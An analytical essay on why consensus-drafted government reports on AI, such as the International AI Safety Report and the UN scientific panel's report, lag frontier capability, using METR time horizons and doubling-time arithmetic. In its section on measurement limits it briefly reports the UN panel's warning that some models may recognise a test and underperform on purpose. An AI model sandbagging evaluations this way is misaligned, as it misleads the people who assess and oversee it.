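# Why consensus-drafted government reports lag frontier AI capability

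## What these reports are and what it means for one to lag

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), commissioned by the UK government, surveys what the most advanced AI systems can do and what harm they might cause. Its writing period ended on 5 December 2024, and it was published in January 2025. Between those dates, OpenAI announced a stronger model, o3, and the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, added a note at the front about test results that the chapters did not cover.

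A consensus-drafted report is an official or officially commissioned assessment whose wording a group of experts or agencies must broadly accept before publication. Governments rely on such reports for much of what they know about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, whether or not the public can use them. Every such report has an evidence cut-off, the date after which it takes in no new findings. The finished draft must then pass clearance, a process of review and approval. AI developers keep working in the meantime, so the report often describes weaker systems than those that exist when an official reads it.

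### Who does what

The International AI Safety Report began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the countries present agreed to support a shared scientific assessment. The UK asked Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and computer scientist at Université de Montréal, to chair it. The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024 with 75 contributing experts. The full report of January 2025 had 96, and the February 2026 report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had more than 100.

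The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short document of principles and procedures, sets out the rules for the first two texts. The chair appoints the writers, who come mostly from universities, think tanks and research institutes, and makes the final decisions on scope and wording. Each participating government nominates one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. Some nominees are academics and others work in ministries. A secretariat collates the panel's comments and coordinates the edits. Its staff come from the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal.

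The chair and secretariat must seek consensus on the panel. If they fail, the chair decides, and a member who still disagrees can put the objection in a footnote or an appendix, so no government has a veto. The UK government named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as an inspiration for its principles, but the IPCC has a much stricter rule, under which government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

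For the 2026 edition, outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the government nominees, senior academic advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society, and the writers incorporated comments where they saw fit. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed both full editions. OpenAI, whose o3 had overtaken the 2025 text, is listed as a reviewer for 2026 but not for 2025. An official of the US Department of Commerce sat on the 2025 panel, but the United States is missing from the panel's 2026 list.

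The other main series belongs to the United Nations. According to the UN's *FAQ*, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, after an open call that drew more than 2,600 applications. No more than two members may share a nationality. The panel must report every year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain, and can issue thematic briefs in between. A UN office coordinates the secretariat, but the UN does not review or approve the findings.

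The UN panel's members elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio therefore leads both series, and several other UN panel members had earlier written for or advised the International AI Safety Report. Because of this overlap, agreement between the two series is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent groups would be.

The panel's first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), appeared on 1 July 2026. Bengio told the General Assembly that seven working groups supplied its content and that a smaller group, with one volunteer from each, made urgent editorial decisions, according to UN Transcripts' automatic transcript, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The report reflects the members' "broad consensus", but no member has to endorse every point. The next annual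 report is to inform a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the *Preliminary Report*'s web page.

Older kinds of official assessment divide the work differently. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private institutions that advise the federal government. A committee of volunteer experts writes and approves each study, anonymous outside experts review the draft, and the agency that pays for the study has no vote on the findings. In a parliamentary committee, politicians decide what the report says. In the British House of Commons, staff usually prepare a draft for the committee's chair after public hearings. The members then go through it paragraph by paragraph, and a majority can approve a passage that the rest oppose.

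A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is a joint judgment by the US intelligence agencies, with dissents noted. Analysts draft it under the National Intelligence Council, the agencies negotiate the text, and their heads approve it. The analysts can also use secret evidence, which people writing public reports normally cannot.

### Why governments want agreement

One good analyst could write a report faster than any of these bodies, but governments fund the slower process mainly because they want a text that other governments will accept. United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) treats expert consensus as a critical component of cooperation between states on new technologies. Nominees to the panel of the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* are also responsible for promoting its findings in their own countries, according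 to the panel's membership notice.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an Advisory Council to secure political buy-in for the UN report. The council could have amended the report's language by a two-thirds vote and would have approved the final text, by consensus if possible. The UN panel as it now works needs no outside approval, so its authority rests on who its members are and how the Assembly chose them.

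Acceptance matters more here than in fields where every country has its own experts. The United Nations panel judges that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. A shared report may be the only independent account available to their governments, which are also the least able to notice when it is out of date.

Error checking is another reason. Mistakes in a claim about biological weapons and in a claim about wages need different specialists to catch them, and a review by a hundred people can include both. This is plausible, though we can't tell from the number of reviewers how many errors they caught.

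Having many authors also helps a report resist lobbying, since a company or a ministry will find it harder to pressure forty people than one. This matters because AI companies know far more about their own models than anyone else does, and the United Nations panel notes that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. UN panel members also disclose their financial interests and promise to take no instructions from governments. They can still be influenced, and Ressa told the General Assembly, in the UN Transcripts record, that the panel had felt pressure from both governments and a research field that industry heavily funds. The International AI Safety Report even invites developers to comment on drafts, and relies on the writers and the chair to reject bad advice.

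### Three kinds of lag

"The report is behind" can mean three different things, and fixing one may not help with the others. Suppose a report has an evidence cut-off of 1 March, and the best AI model on that day scores 40% on a science exam.

**Staleness** is lag that arises because newer developments have overtaken a statement that was true at the cut-off. Suppose a report correctly gives a score of 40% at the cut-off, but a newer model scores 65% by the time the report is published on 1 September. A shorter gap between cut-off and publication would have helped, as would an update, but bolder wording would not. Staleness also keeps growing during the report's time in use, which runs from its publication until it is replaced or updated.

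**Understatement** is lag that arises when a report says less than the evidence at its cut-off supported. Suppose the authors had the 40% result, but two reviewers distrusted it, and the final text put the best models at "about a quarter" of the questions. That figure was already too low when the authors wrote it, so publishing sooner would not have helped. The remedy is to change the rules for reaching agreement and the kinds of evidence that authors will accept.

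**Under-forecasting** is lag caused by predicting too little progress. The invented report also predicts that the best score will probably stay below 50% until the end of the following year, but a model passes 50% in July. A report can under-forecast even if it describes the present perfectly. One miss is weak evidence of a fault in the method, since events given a 20% chance should still happen one time in five. A run of misses in the same direction is much stronger evidence.

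Staleness and understatement add up, and simple arithmetic keeps them apart. Let C(t) be the capability that public evidence supports at date t, R the level that the report describes, c the cut-off and r the day of reading. Then

C(r) − R = [C(r) − C(c)] + [C(c) − R].

The first bracket is staleness and the second is understatement. If the invented report gives a figure of 25% and an official reads it on 1 September, the total gap is 65 − 25 = 40 points, of which 25 are staleness and 15 are understatement. Under-forecasting is not part of the sum, because it is the difference between a prediction and what happened later.

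OpenAI very probably had o3 running before 5 December 2024, but no outside author could have cited results that the company had not released. Because the definition is limited to public results, the 2025 report counts as stale rather than as an understatement.

### Two yardsticks

Scores on a single exam are a poor measure of progress over several years, because models eventually approach the maximum score. According to the United Nations panel, the best score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level scientific reasoning, rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95% in 2026, so later models can gain only about five more points. Two other measures leave more room for improvement.

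The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, publishes the best-known series. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run a model on the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. In simplified form the curve is

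p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon: at t = h the formula gives one half. The hours are always the human's. A model with a horizon of one hour may finish the work in minutes.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate used to define it. With b = 1, the 80% horizon is only a quarter of the 50% horizon. Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can "reliably" complete some coding tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before, but those figures should not be compared with a 50% horizon.

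Growth in the horizon can be measured by its doubling time, the time a measure of capability takes to double. A chart in the United Nations report gives a doubling time of 6.6 months for the earlier years of METR's series and 4.6 months since October 2024. Over m months the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(m/d), where d is the doubling time in months. A figure that is one year old is therefore too low by a factor of about 3.5 at the earlier rate and about 6 at the later one, so the same drafting schedule now produces a larger error.

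The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for each model that Epoch AI, a research institute, now computes from roughly 40 benchmarks, or standardised tests. The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so two models can be placed on the same scale without having taken all the same tests. The same UN chart shows the best score rising by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year afterwards. A point has no meaning outside the scale, and a gain of 15 points is not a gain of 15%, but the index can still be used to convert a gap into time. At the recent pace, a report that is ten points behind is about eight months behind.

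Both measures have limits. The time horizon is based mostly on software tasks, with some research tasks, so it provides little evidence of how well a model could teach a class or run a clinic. It also requires long enough tasks, since a model that finishes nearly everything in the set can only be given a minimum horizon. The ECI inherits the faults of its benchmarks. The United Nations panel warns that models may have memorised published answers, which raises scores, and that some may recognise a test and underperform on purpose, which lowers them.

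Neither measures the effects of AI once people use it. The panel cites research that found a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and Danish data with effects close to zero. The difference probably has more to do with firms and labour markets than with the models. A report can therefore be right or wrong about jobs whether its time horizon and benchmark scores are current or a year old.

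## How far behind the reports have been

Three official reports contain statements about AI capability precise enough to check against later results: the 2025 and 2026 editions of the International AI Safety Report, and the United Nations panel's July 2026 report. How far behind the reports were depends on the date of the check.

For software work, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* makes the dating fairly easy, because the web page logs the day each model joined the series. OpenAI's o3 joined on 16 April 2025 and GPT-5 on 6 August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 joined on 19 December 2025 and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026. The log has gaps, because a measurement usually takes at least one to two weeks and METR skips some releases. In May 2026 it had no figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3, so a report that matches the log could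 still be behind the best existing model.

| Report and statement | At the cut-off | At publication | Afterwards | Kind of lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, January 2025: chapters written before o3 | No public o3 results | o3 far ahead on several hard tests | Gold-medal scores at the mathematics olympiad, July 2025 | Staleness |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026: agents "reliably" complete some half-hour coding tasks | 25 minutes at 80% success, just over 2 hours at 50% | About 5 hours at 50% | 1.5 hours at 80% in April 2026, about 3 hours in May (new test suite) | Mostly staleness |
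| The same: tasks of several hours by 2027 if the trend continues | Forecast | Forecast | About 3 hours at 80% in May 2026 | Under-forecasting |
| The same: even odds of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 | Forecast | Forecast | 88% by spring 2026 | Under-forecasting |
| United Nations, July 2026: multi-step projects are a limitation | About 3 hours at 80% in May 2026 | The May figures were eight weeks old | Six months end in January 2027 | Arguably mild understatement |
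| The same: tasks of days or weeks "soon" | Forecast | Forecast | Six months end in January 2027 | Too vague to grade |
| The same: benchmark scores to spring 2026 | Current | A few weeks to a few months old | Six months end in January 2027 | Little at publication |

### The 2025 report and o3

When Bengio wrote his two-page chair's note, OpenAI had announced results for o3 but not released the model. He reported that o3 did much better than any earlier model on several of the field's hardest tests in programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning, and that it beat many, but not all, human experts on some of them. A chart beside the text plots scores on four tests: FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), ARC-AGI (abstract reasoning), AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition for elite students) and SWE-bench (software engineering).

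Bengio also wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently". He presumably meant ARC-AGI, the only abstract reasoning test on the chart. This admission from the chair of an official assessment suggests that the experts a government would consult had under-forecast progress. It is weak as a measurement, because Bengio gave neither a date nor a probability for his earlier belief. The report's key findings left open how fast future progress would be.

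The chapters lagged because their information had gone out of date, and a short note written by Bengio alone reduced that lag. The note mentions R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, so Bengio was still adding new developments during the month of publication.

He could not redo the chapters on risk in two pages. He explained that earlier gains in science and programming had brought more evidence of risks such as cyber and biological attacks, and that o3 also had implications for jobs, energy use and loss of control. He asked readers of the risk assessments to keep in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the writers finished. An official who turns to the chapter on cyber offence finds an assessment written before o3, with no estimate of how much to adjust it.

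Nobody outside OpenAI could have given a good estimate in January. Bengio noted that there was no public information about how o3 handled real-world, open-ended tasks, and none to confirm or rule out major new risks. When the report came out, nobody could place its description of the frontier on METR's time-horizon scale, because METR did not introduce that scale until March 2025 or add o3 to it until April.

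According to the chart's caption, some of the newer models, including o3, had better supporting software and used more computing power while answering. Part of the jump in scores therefore came from using more computing power on each question. Bengio expected this method, known as inference scaling, to allow further advances, and pointed to R1 as a sign that its cost would come down. The advances came during 2025, when, according to Bengio and colleagues, inference scaling spread to many developers and brought particularly large gains on complex reasoning.

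By July 2025, six months after publication, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad under competition-like conditions, enough for a gold medal. The United Nations panel later said this came much earlier than many experts had predicted. The interim report of May 2024 had also become dated. Eight months after it appeared, Bengio described newer models as markedly better at programming and scientific reasoning.

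### Half an hour in February, three hours in May

The 2026 edition came out on 3 February 2026. Its opening list of developments gives the half-hour figure for coding agents. Later, Bengio and colleagues report more exactly that the most capable systems succeed 50% of the time on software tasks lasting just over two hours, and 80% of the time on tasks lasting 25 minutes.

These numbers fit GPT-5, for which METR gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. If they do come from GPT-5, the report's main measure of what agents can do was six months old at publication. The report used newer evidence elsewhere, in a chart of benchmark scores that runs to November 2025. By January 2026 the leading model in METR's series was Claude Opus 4.5, which could complete tasks of roughly five hours about half the time.

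The best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) by the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and skilled generalist forecasters about the future of AI. It rose to 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview. Compared with half an hour, the time horizon was three times as long after eleven weeks and six times as long after three months.

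The sixfold gap in three months, between half an hour and three hours, exaggerates the speed of progress because the two figures come from somewhat different tests. Between the measurements, METR moved to a new suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks instead of 170, and 31 tasks of eight hours or longer instead of 14 (METR 2026). Estimates for the same models changed, which METR attributes mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs, with a relatively small share due to new evaluation software. METR also corrected a statistical mistake in early March 2026.

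The interval is misleading too. If the half-hour figure describes a model from August 2025, the growth took about nine months, which is still fast. The doubling between April and May reflects the day METR published one measurement, so it doesn't measure how much AI improved in those three weeks. Anthropic had also limited access to Mythos to selected organisations, so the April figure would have been more useful to an official asking in May what an ordinary ministry could buy, at least among the models METR had measured.

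None of this accounts for the whole gap. Even on the generous assumption that the new suite alone doubled every estimate, the May figure would still be three times what officials had read in February. Most of that difference built up after the report came out.

The report's wording may have added some understatement. According to METR, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on about another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It could therefore reliably complete *some* tasks of around two hours as early as August 2025. The half hour in the report is the task length at which the average success rate falls to about 80%. "Reliably complete some tasks" describes that loosely and makes the models sound weaker than they were. In fairness to the writers, METR's page went live three days after their report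 appeared.

The half-hour figure may also have misled people less than its age suggests, because Bengio and colleagues warned that the benchmark tasks lack features of real software work, such as incomplete information and coordination with other people, and that 80% success is probably too low for many professional uses. METR has similar reservations. Its tasks resemble work that a new hire or freelancer could do without knowing the project, and its human times probably overestimate how long an expert would need. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. A ministry that wanted to know whether agents could replace a team of engineers needed these warnings at least as much as the newest horizon estimate.

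### Forecasts that came true too early

The 2026 edition also projects that AI systems could complete tasks of several hours by 2027 and of several days by 2030, assuming that the 80% horizon keeps doubling every seven months. Another passage gives 2027–2028 for hours-long projects.

It is easy to work out when that trend would have reached the May figure. If the horizon is h₀ at the start and doubles every d months, the time it needs to reach h is

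m = d × log₂(h / h₀).

A horizon of 186 minutes is 2.9 doublings above the 25 minutes of August 2025. At seven months per doubling, reaching it would take about 20 months, until April 2027. METR reported it in May 2026, eleven months sooner. The UN panel's more recent doubling time of 4.6 months gives September 2026, which is still four months late. The UN figure describes the 50% horizon, but METR finds very similar trends for both horizons. Some of the difference is again due to the new test suite. The authors also said "if", so they extended a trend without predicting that it would hold, but many readers will have taken it as a prediction, and it was too low.

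The forecasts for mathematics were further off. Bengio and colleagues cite a Forecasting Research Institute study in which experts gave a 50% chance that models would reach 55% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027, and 75% by 2030. The United Nations panel reports that the best FrontierMath score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% by spring 2026. So models passed the level that experts expected for 2030 within a few months of Bengio and colleagues publishing their report. The two sets of problems may not be identical. The panel's figure covers three tiers of difficulty, and if these include problems above undergraduate level, the experts underestimated progress by even more than the gap between the percentages.

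The same subject gives the best evidence of a tension within the 2026 text. Its table of things that most experts agree AI cannot do includes solving mathematics and science problems that "require novel insight or heavy compositional reasoning". A few lines later, the authors report the olympiad gold medals. One can defend the table by reserving "novel insight" for original research. But the authors don't define the phrase, and a reader who knew the olympiad would probably have thought the table understated AI's abilities on the day it appeared.

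There is only weak evidence that committee drafting caused the low forecasts, since people who work in quite different ways made similar mistakes. Respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey did not have to agree on a text with anyone. The median expert expected the best 80% horizon at the end of the year to be 3.4 hours. The median superforecaster, a generalist with a strong record of predictions, expected 3.5 hours, and the median member of the public expected 3. The survey opened on 20 April, when the record was 1.5 hours. By 8 May, with the survey still open, Mythos had raised the record by more than four fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by December.

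Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, also wrote in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that agentic coding had progressed faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon a model would need to automate coding, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

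So under-forecasting in 2026 was common among people who follow AI closely, and agreement rules can't be its main cause, though they may have made it worse. The official report's seven-month doubling time was slower than the 5.5 months that Kokotajlo and Lifland abandoned as too slow. But that could equally be because the report relied on a six-year average, as a single author could just as easily have done, while the two forecasters gave more weight to recent models.

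### The UN panel on multi-step projects

The United Nations panel had a late cut-off for such a document. Its executive summary lists "executing complex or multi-step projects" among the remaining limitations of AI, alongside reliability, factual accuracy, physical systems and languages that AI handles less well. On the next page, the panel writes that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months, and that if this continues, agents will "soon" complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks.

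The panel had access to METR's newest figures, since it cites METR's page of 8 May 2026, the day METR added Mythos to the series. That day METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, which suggests that the best model's 50% horizon had reached the limit of what those tasks can reliably measure. Sixteen hours is two working days, so at a 50% success rate, models could more or less complete tasks of "days" two months before the panel said this would happen in the near future. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was about three hours, less than half a working day.

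The same formula shows how much "soon" depends on this choice. If the horizon doubles every four to seven months, an 80% horizon of about three hours reaches two working days between February and September 2027, and a 40-hour week between August 2027 and July 2028. A 50% horizon of 16 hours reaches 40 hours earlier, between October 2026 and February 2027. All of these dates could pass for "soon", and the panel named neither a date nor a success rate, so nobody will be able to show that the forecast was wrong. That vagueness also gives a finance ministry or a regulator little to plan with.

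The executive summary's sentence about multi-step projects is at worst a mild understatement of what AI could do at the cut-off. Elsewhere, the panel describes how advanced models found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance, and how one built reliable attacks from known flaws in Linux. That work takes many steps, as do three-hour programming tasks. A defender of the panel could answer that "complex" projects are the ones METR's tidy, automatically scored tasks leave out, and that agents remain much weaker there. That reading seems fair, but the summary doesn't spell it out. A few more words, such as "long projects with unclear goals", would have removed the understatement.

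Those few words would have been worth adding, because many people will read only the executive summary. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offers the summary on its web page in all six official UN languages, but the full report only in English and French. The cyber examples are in a box on page 35 of the full report, so readers of the Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish version get the list of limitations without them.

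The body of the report also contains old material. The highest mark on the scale of the United Nations chart of METR's series is four hours, so the chart seems to stop at models from around the turn of the year. The panel also uses an older result from RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, in which agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but did less well at eight hours. For this result, it warns that models have improved since and that the result is "a floor, not a ceiling". Readers can therefore tell that the result understates current capability, though not by how much. The executive summary gives no direction of error for its list of limitations.

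### Statements that held up

Much else in the UN report was close to current. Its benchmark chart runs to April or May 2026. The panel put the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, at 45%, up from 8% sixteen months earlier. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which an agent must reproduce known software vulnerabilities, the panel reported 83.1% for the newest preview models, compared with 66.6% for the previous generation and 22.6% a year before.

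It also reports that Mozilla made 423 security fixes to its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025, after it started using advanced models to look for flaws. One of the panel's sources for company revenue is dated 28 May, less than five weeks before publication.

These figures are strong evidence that a large, diverse body can be up to date. The panel agreed on a text that contained results from the same spring. It probably helped that the newest items were easy to add. A test score or a company's announcement can go into a box or chart without anyone reopening a chapter's argument, whereas a new judgment about how much autonomy agents have would need discussion.

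The report was also current partly because the panel took companies' word. Its account of Mythos relies largely on Anthropic's publications and a post by Mozilla's engineers. The panel writes that "AI developers" reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code, but the only source it cites is an April 2026 blog post by Google's chief executive. The figure was recent, but the panel stated it more broadly than the source did.

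Older statements about AI's weaknesses have stayed accurate longer than those about its strengths. In February, Bengio and colleagues listed household robotics, languages with little digital presence and text free of false statements among the things AI could not yet manage well. Their evidence included a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. Five months later the UN panel still named all three weaknesses, citing a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. The two groups overlap, so the UN panel's list is not independent confirmation, but its examples are different and support the same conclusion.

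A few statements stayed true because they were phrased as minimums. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that leading models score "over 80%" on GPQA, the science test, and that "at least 700 million" people use leading AI systems every week. By July the United Nations panel could report scores of around 95% and more than a billion weekly users of conversational AI. The February statements had become less useful, and counting only false statements would not reveal this.

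### No rate of error from three reports

Hand-picked cases cannot show how often official reports are out of date, or by how many months on average. The three reports here come from only two series. Most of their checkable statements concern coding and mathematics, where models improved quickly and researchers measured them often. Someone who chose statements about household robots or the Tigrinya language instead would conclude that the reports hardly lag.

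Calculating a real error rate would require a fixed list of reports and a random sample of their statements. Graders would also have to agree in advance on what counts as wrong, including how to grade a stated minimum that is still true or a prediction that says "soon" without giving a date. No one appears to have graded official capability statements systematically in this way.

The closest available evidence is Bengio and colleagues' judgment that developments since January 2025 had "largely remained consistent with the rapid AI progress trajectories" in the previous edition of their own series. They were assessing their own work and published no scores. The judgment is still informative because the 2025 edition had allowed for slow progress as well as fast, and actual progress was at the fast end of that range. An official who had planned for the middle of the range would have been unprepared,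 even though Bengio and colleagues could fairly describe the report as correct.

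## How the drafting calendar makes a report old

The 2026 International AI Safety Report took a year from the start of planning to publication, and the UN panel's first report took ten months from the resolution that created the panel. An official can't work out the age of the evidence from those totals. Time spent choosing a panel's members doesn't make the report less accurate if they start gathering evidence afterwards, but every finding gets a month older for each month between the evidence cut-off and publication, and for each month the report then stays in use.

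### The stages and how long they take

Commissioning took up most of the UN panel's calendar. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August 2025, the open call for members ran from 25 September to 31 October, and the members first met on 3 March 2026. They published on 1 July, 309 days after the resolution and 120 days after that meeting. Governments waited longer for a report because of the slow start, but the delay did little to make its evidence older.

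Scoping comes next. For the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues list a planning phase from February to July 2025. After wide consultation, the team narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI and dropped subjects the previous edition had covered, such as privacy and copyright. Planning doesn't make later test results any older, but it can settle the report's questions too early. If a new kind of AI system appears in October, writers working from a July outline may have no chapter to put it in.

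The US National Academies settle the questions even earlier. Their staff and board members agree with the sponsor on a formal "statement of task" and the study's duration and cost before they select a committee (National Academies, 2016).

Drafting and review overlap because outside specialists comment on early drafts. The 2026 edition used evidence published before December 2025, which left about four months between the end of planning and the evidence cut-off. For the first two texts in the series, the UK government required the government nominees to meet at least twice and to see a near-final version.

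Each round of review probably makes new evidence harder to add, even before the official cut-off. Once nominees from thirty countries have commented on a passage, a writer who inserts last week's test result is adding something none of them has checked. The safe choice is to leave the passage alone, so parts of a chapter can be older than the cut-off suggests. This isn't inevitable, since the UN panel's report, published on 1 July, cited a source dated 28 May.

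Some official bodies consult for much longer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does audits and research for the US Congress, publishes guides to good practice in areas such as estimating project costs. It leaves the drafts open for public comment for one to two years, according to GAO (2019). That is reasonable for cost estimates, where good practice changes slowly.

The AI reports were cleared and published fairly quickly. The UK government (2025) published the 2025 edition on 29 January, 55 days after the writing period ended. The 2026 edition took about nine weeks from cut-off to publication, and the UN panel took at most 34 days. The agency that pays for a National Academies study cannot delay its publication, according to PolicyRisk, an unofficial reference site, although the study must first pass the Academies' own review committee.

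The last stage, time in use, is much longer. The first Key Update to the 2025 edition, a shorter text on new capabilities, came out on 15 October 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025). That was 259 days after the full report. The next full edition came out 370 days after the previous one. The UN panel's first report will be about ten months old when its successor is due in May 2027.

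### Calculating the age of the evidence

Let a be the age of the evidence at the cut-off, g the time from cut-off to publication, and u the time from publication to reading. Then

age of evidence when read = a + g + u,

capability multiple missed = 2^((a + g + u)/d),

where d is the doubling time in the same units. A multiple of 3 means that the time horizon has tripled since the date of the evidence. The terms g and u produce staleness. The first term, a, covers delays that occurred before the cut-off, such as the months between a test and the paper that describes it.

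The table applies the formula to the 2025 edition, with *a* set to zero. The doubling times of seven and four months are the ends of the range in the UN panel's report.

| Interval | Days | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off to publication | 55 | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Publication to first Key Update | 259 | 2.3 times | 4.4 times |
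| Cut-off to first Key Update | 314 | 2.8 times | 6 times |
| Cut-off to next full edition | 425 | 4 times | 11 times |

The slower rate is consistent with Bengio and colleagues' report that task length for coding agents at least tripled in a year. That growth implies a doubling time of about 7.6 months or less.

The report therefore aged far more while in use than during clearance. The period from publication to the first Key Update was 4.7 times as long as the 55 days from cut-off to publication, so it contained 4.7 times as many doublings, whatever the doubling time was. Some of those 55 days must also have gone to editing and production, so clearance accounted for even less of the delay.

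Halving the report's time in use would have reduced the growth it missed by more than eliminating the 55 days between cut-off and publication. On the day of the Key Update, the report had missed growth of 2.8 to 6 times. If the secretariat had cut the 55 days to zero, the range would have been 2.3 to 4.4. If the secretariat had kept the 55 days but halved the time in use, it would have been 1.8 to 2.9.

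This comparison uses the worst case, the last day before the update. If officials had consulted the report evenly over the 259 days, the average reader would have opened it about 130 days after publication, and time in use would still have accounted for 70% of the evidence's age. But if nearly everyone had read the report in its first month, the weeks before publication would have mattered more. A summit probably brings many readers at once, though civil servants who draft rules or budgets later in the year also need something to cite.

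### Slower bodies

Drafting at GAO takes much longer. Its technology assessments are detailed reports that explain a technology and its effects on society to Congress. In its entry in the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, a network of bodies that assess technology for parliaments, GAO describes a process designed to issue each assessment within 12 months of starting. EPTA's page *Artificial Intelligence* covers one of these assessments, on the environmental and human effects of generative AI. GAO started it in November 2023 and finished it in April 2025, about 17 months later.

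GAO's workload suggests that this long project was not an exception. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), an account of its services to Congress, reports that GAO issued six technology assessments in 2024. It lists seven under way in early 2025 in one place and nine in another. If projects start and finish at a steady rate, their average duration is the number under way divided by the number finished per year, which gives 14 to 18 months.

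GAO had 49 people on its science and technology team in 2019 and expected to have 175 in 2025. Before the expansion, its technology assessment group issued one to three major assessments a year. The extra staff have clearly helped GAO cover more subjects, but there is less evidence that they have made full assessments quicker. GAO has recently made changes so that it can issue shorter assessments faster, including one on the development of generative AI. It also produces two-page briefings, called Science & Tech Spotlights, in three months each.

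A typical National Academies study takes 18 to 24 months, according to PolicyRisk. This range is only a rough guide, because the Academies and the sponsor agree on the length of each study separately. IPCC assessment cycles are longer, at roughly six to seven years.

Long drafting makes a report most out of date if the writers collect their evidence at the start and never replace it. The next table shows how much the time horizon would grow between the start of drafting and publication in that case.

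| Report | Start of work to publication | Growth missed, 7-month doubling | Growth missed, 4-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel, from its first meeting | 4 months | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| International AI Safety Report 2026, from the end of planning | 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| GAO, if it meets its 12-month aim | 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| GAO on the effects of generative AI | 17 months | 5.4 times | 19 times |
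| National Academies, typical study | 18–24 months | 6–11 times | 23–64 times |

In this worst case, drafting adds more to the age of a GAO assessment's evidence than time since publication does, if the assessment is read within about 17 months of publication. The result from the International AI Safety Report therefore doesn't apply to slow bodies unless they update their evidence late in drafting. A committee that works for two years but rechecks every capability claim in its final month could publish a report as current as the UN panel's.

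Slow bodies often have no fixed date for replacing a report, so it can stay in use for years, and that time eventually adds as much to its age as drafting did. GAO issued a general assessment of AI in March 2018. According to GAO's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021), its AI assessments of December 2019 and November 2020 covered drug development and patient care. They were useful additions, but neither replaced the 2018 report.

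Slow drafting does much less harm when the subject changes slowly. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published on 22 April 2025, reports that data centres used about 4% of US electricity in 2022. This figure, one of the report's central ones, was about 28 months old at publication. GAO's work took 17 of those months, and the rest had passed before it began. GAO also cites an estimate that the share could reach 6% in 2026, which implies a doubling time of almost seven years. At that rate, the share would have risen from 4% to about 5% in 28 months. Over the same period, a time horizon that doubled every seven months would have grown 16-fold, and one that doubled every four months 128-fold.

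GAO said that definitive statements about the risks of generative AI are difficult to make, partly because the technology is evolving rapidly and partly because developers refuse to disclose some technical information.

### Where the formula can mislead

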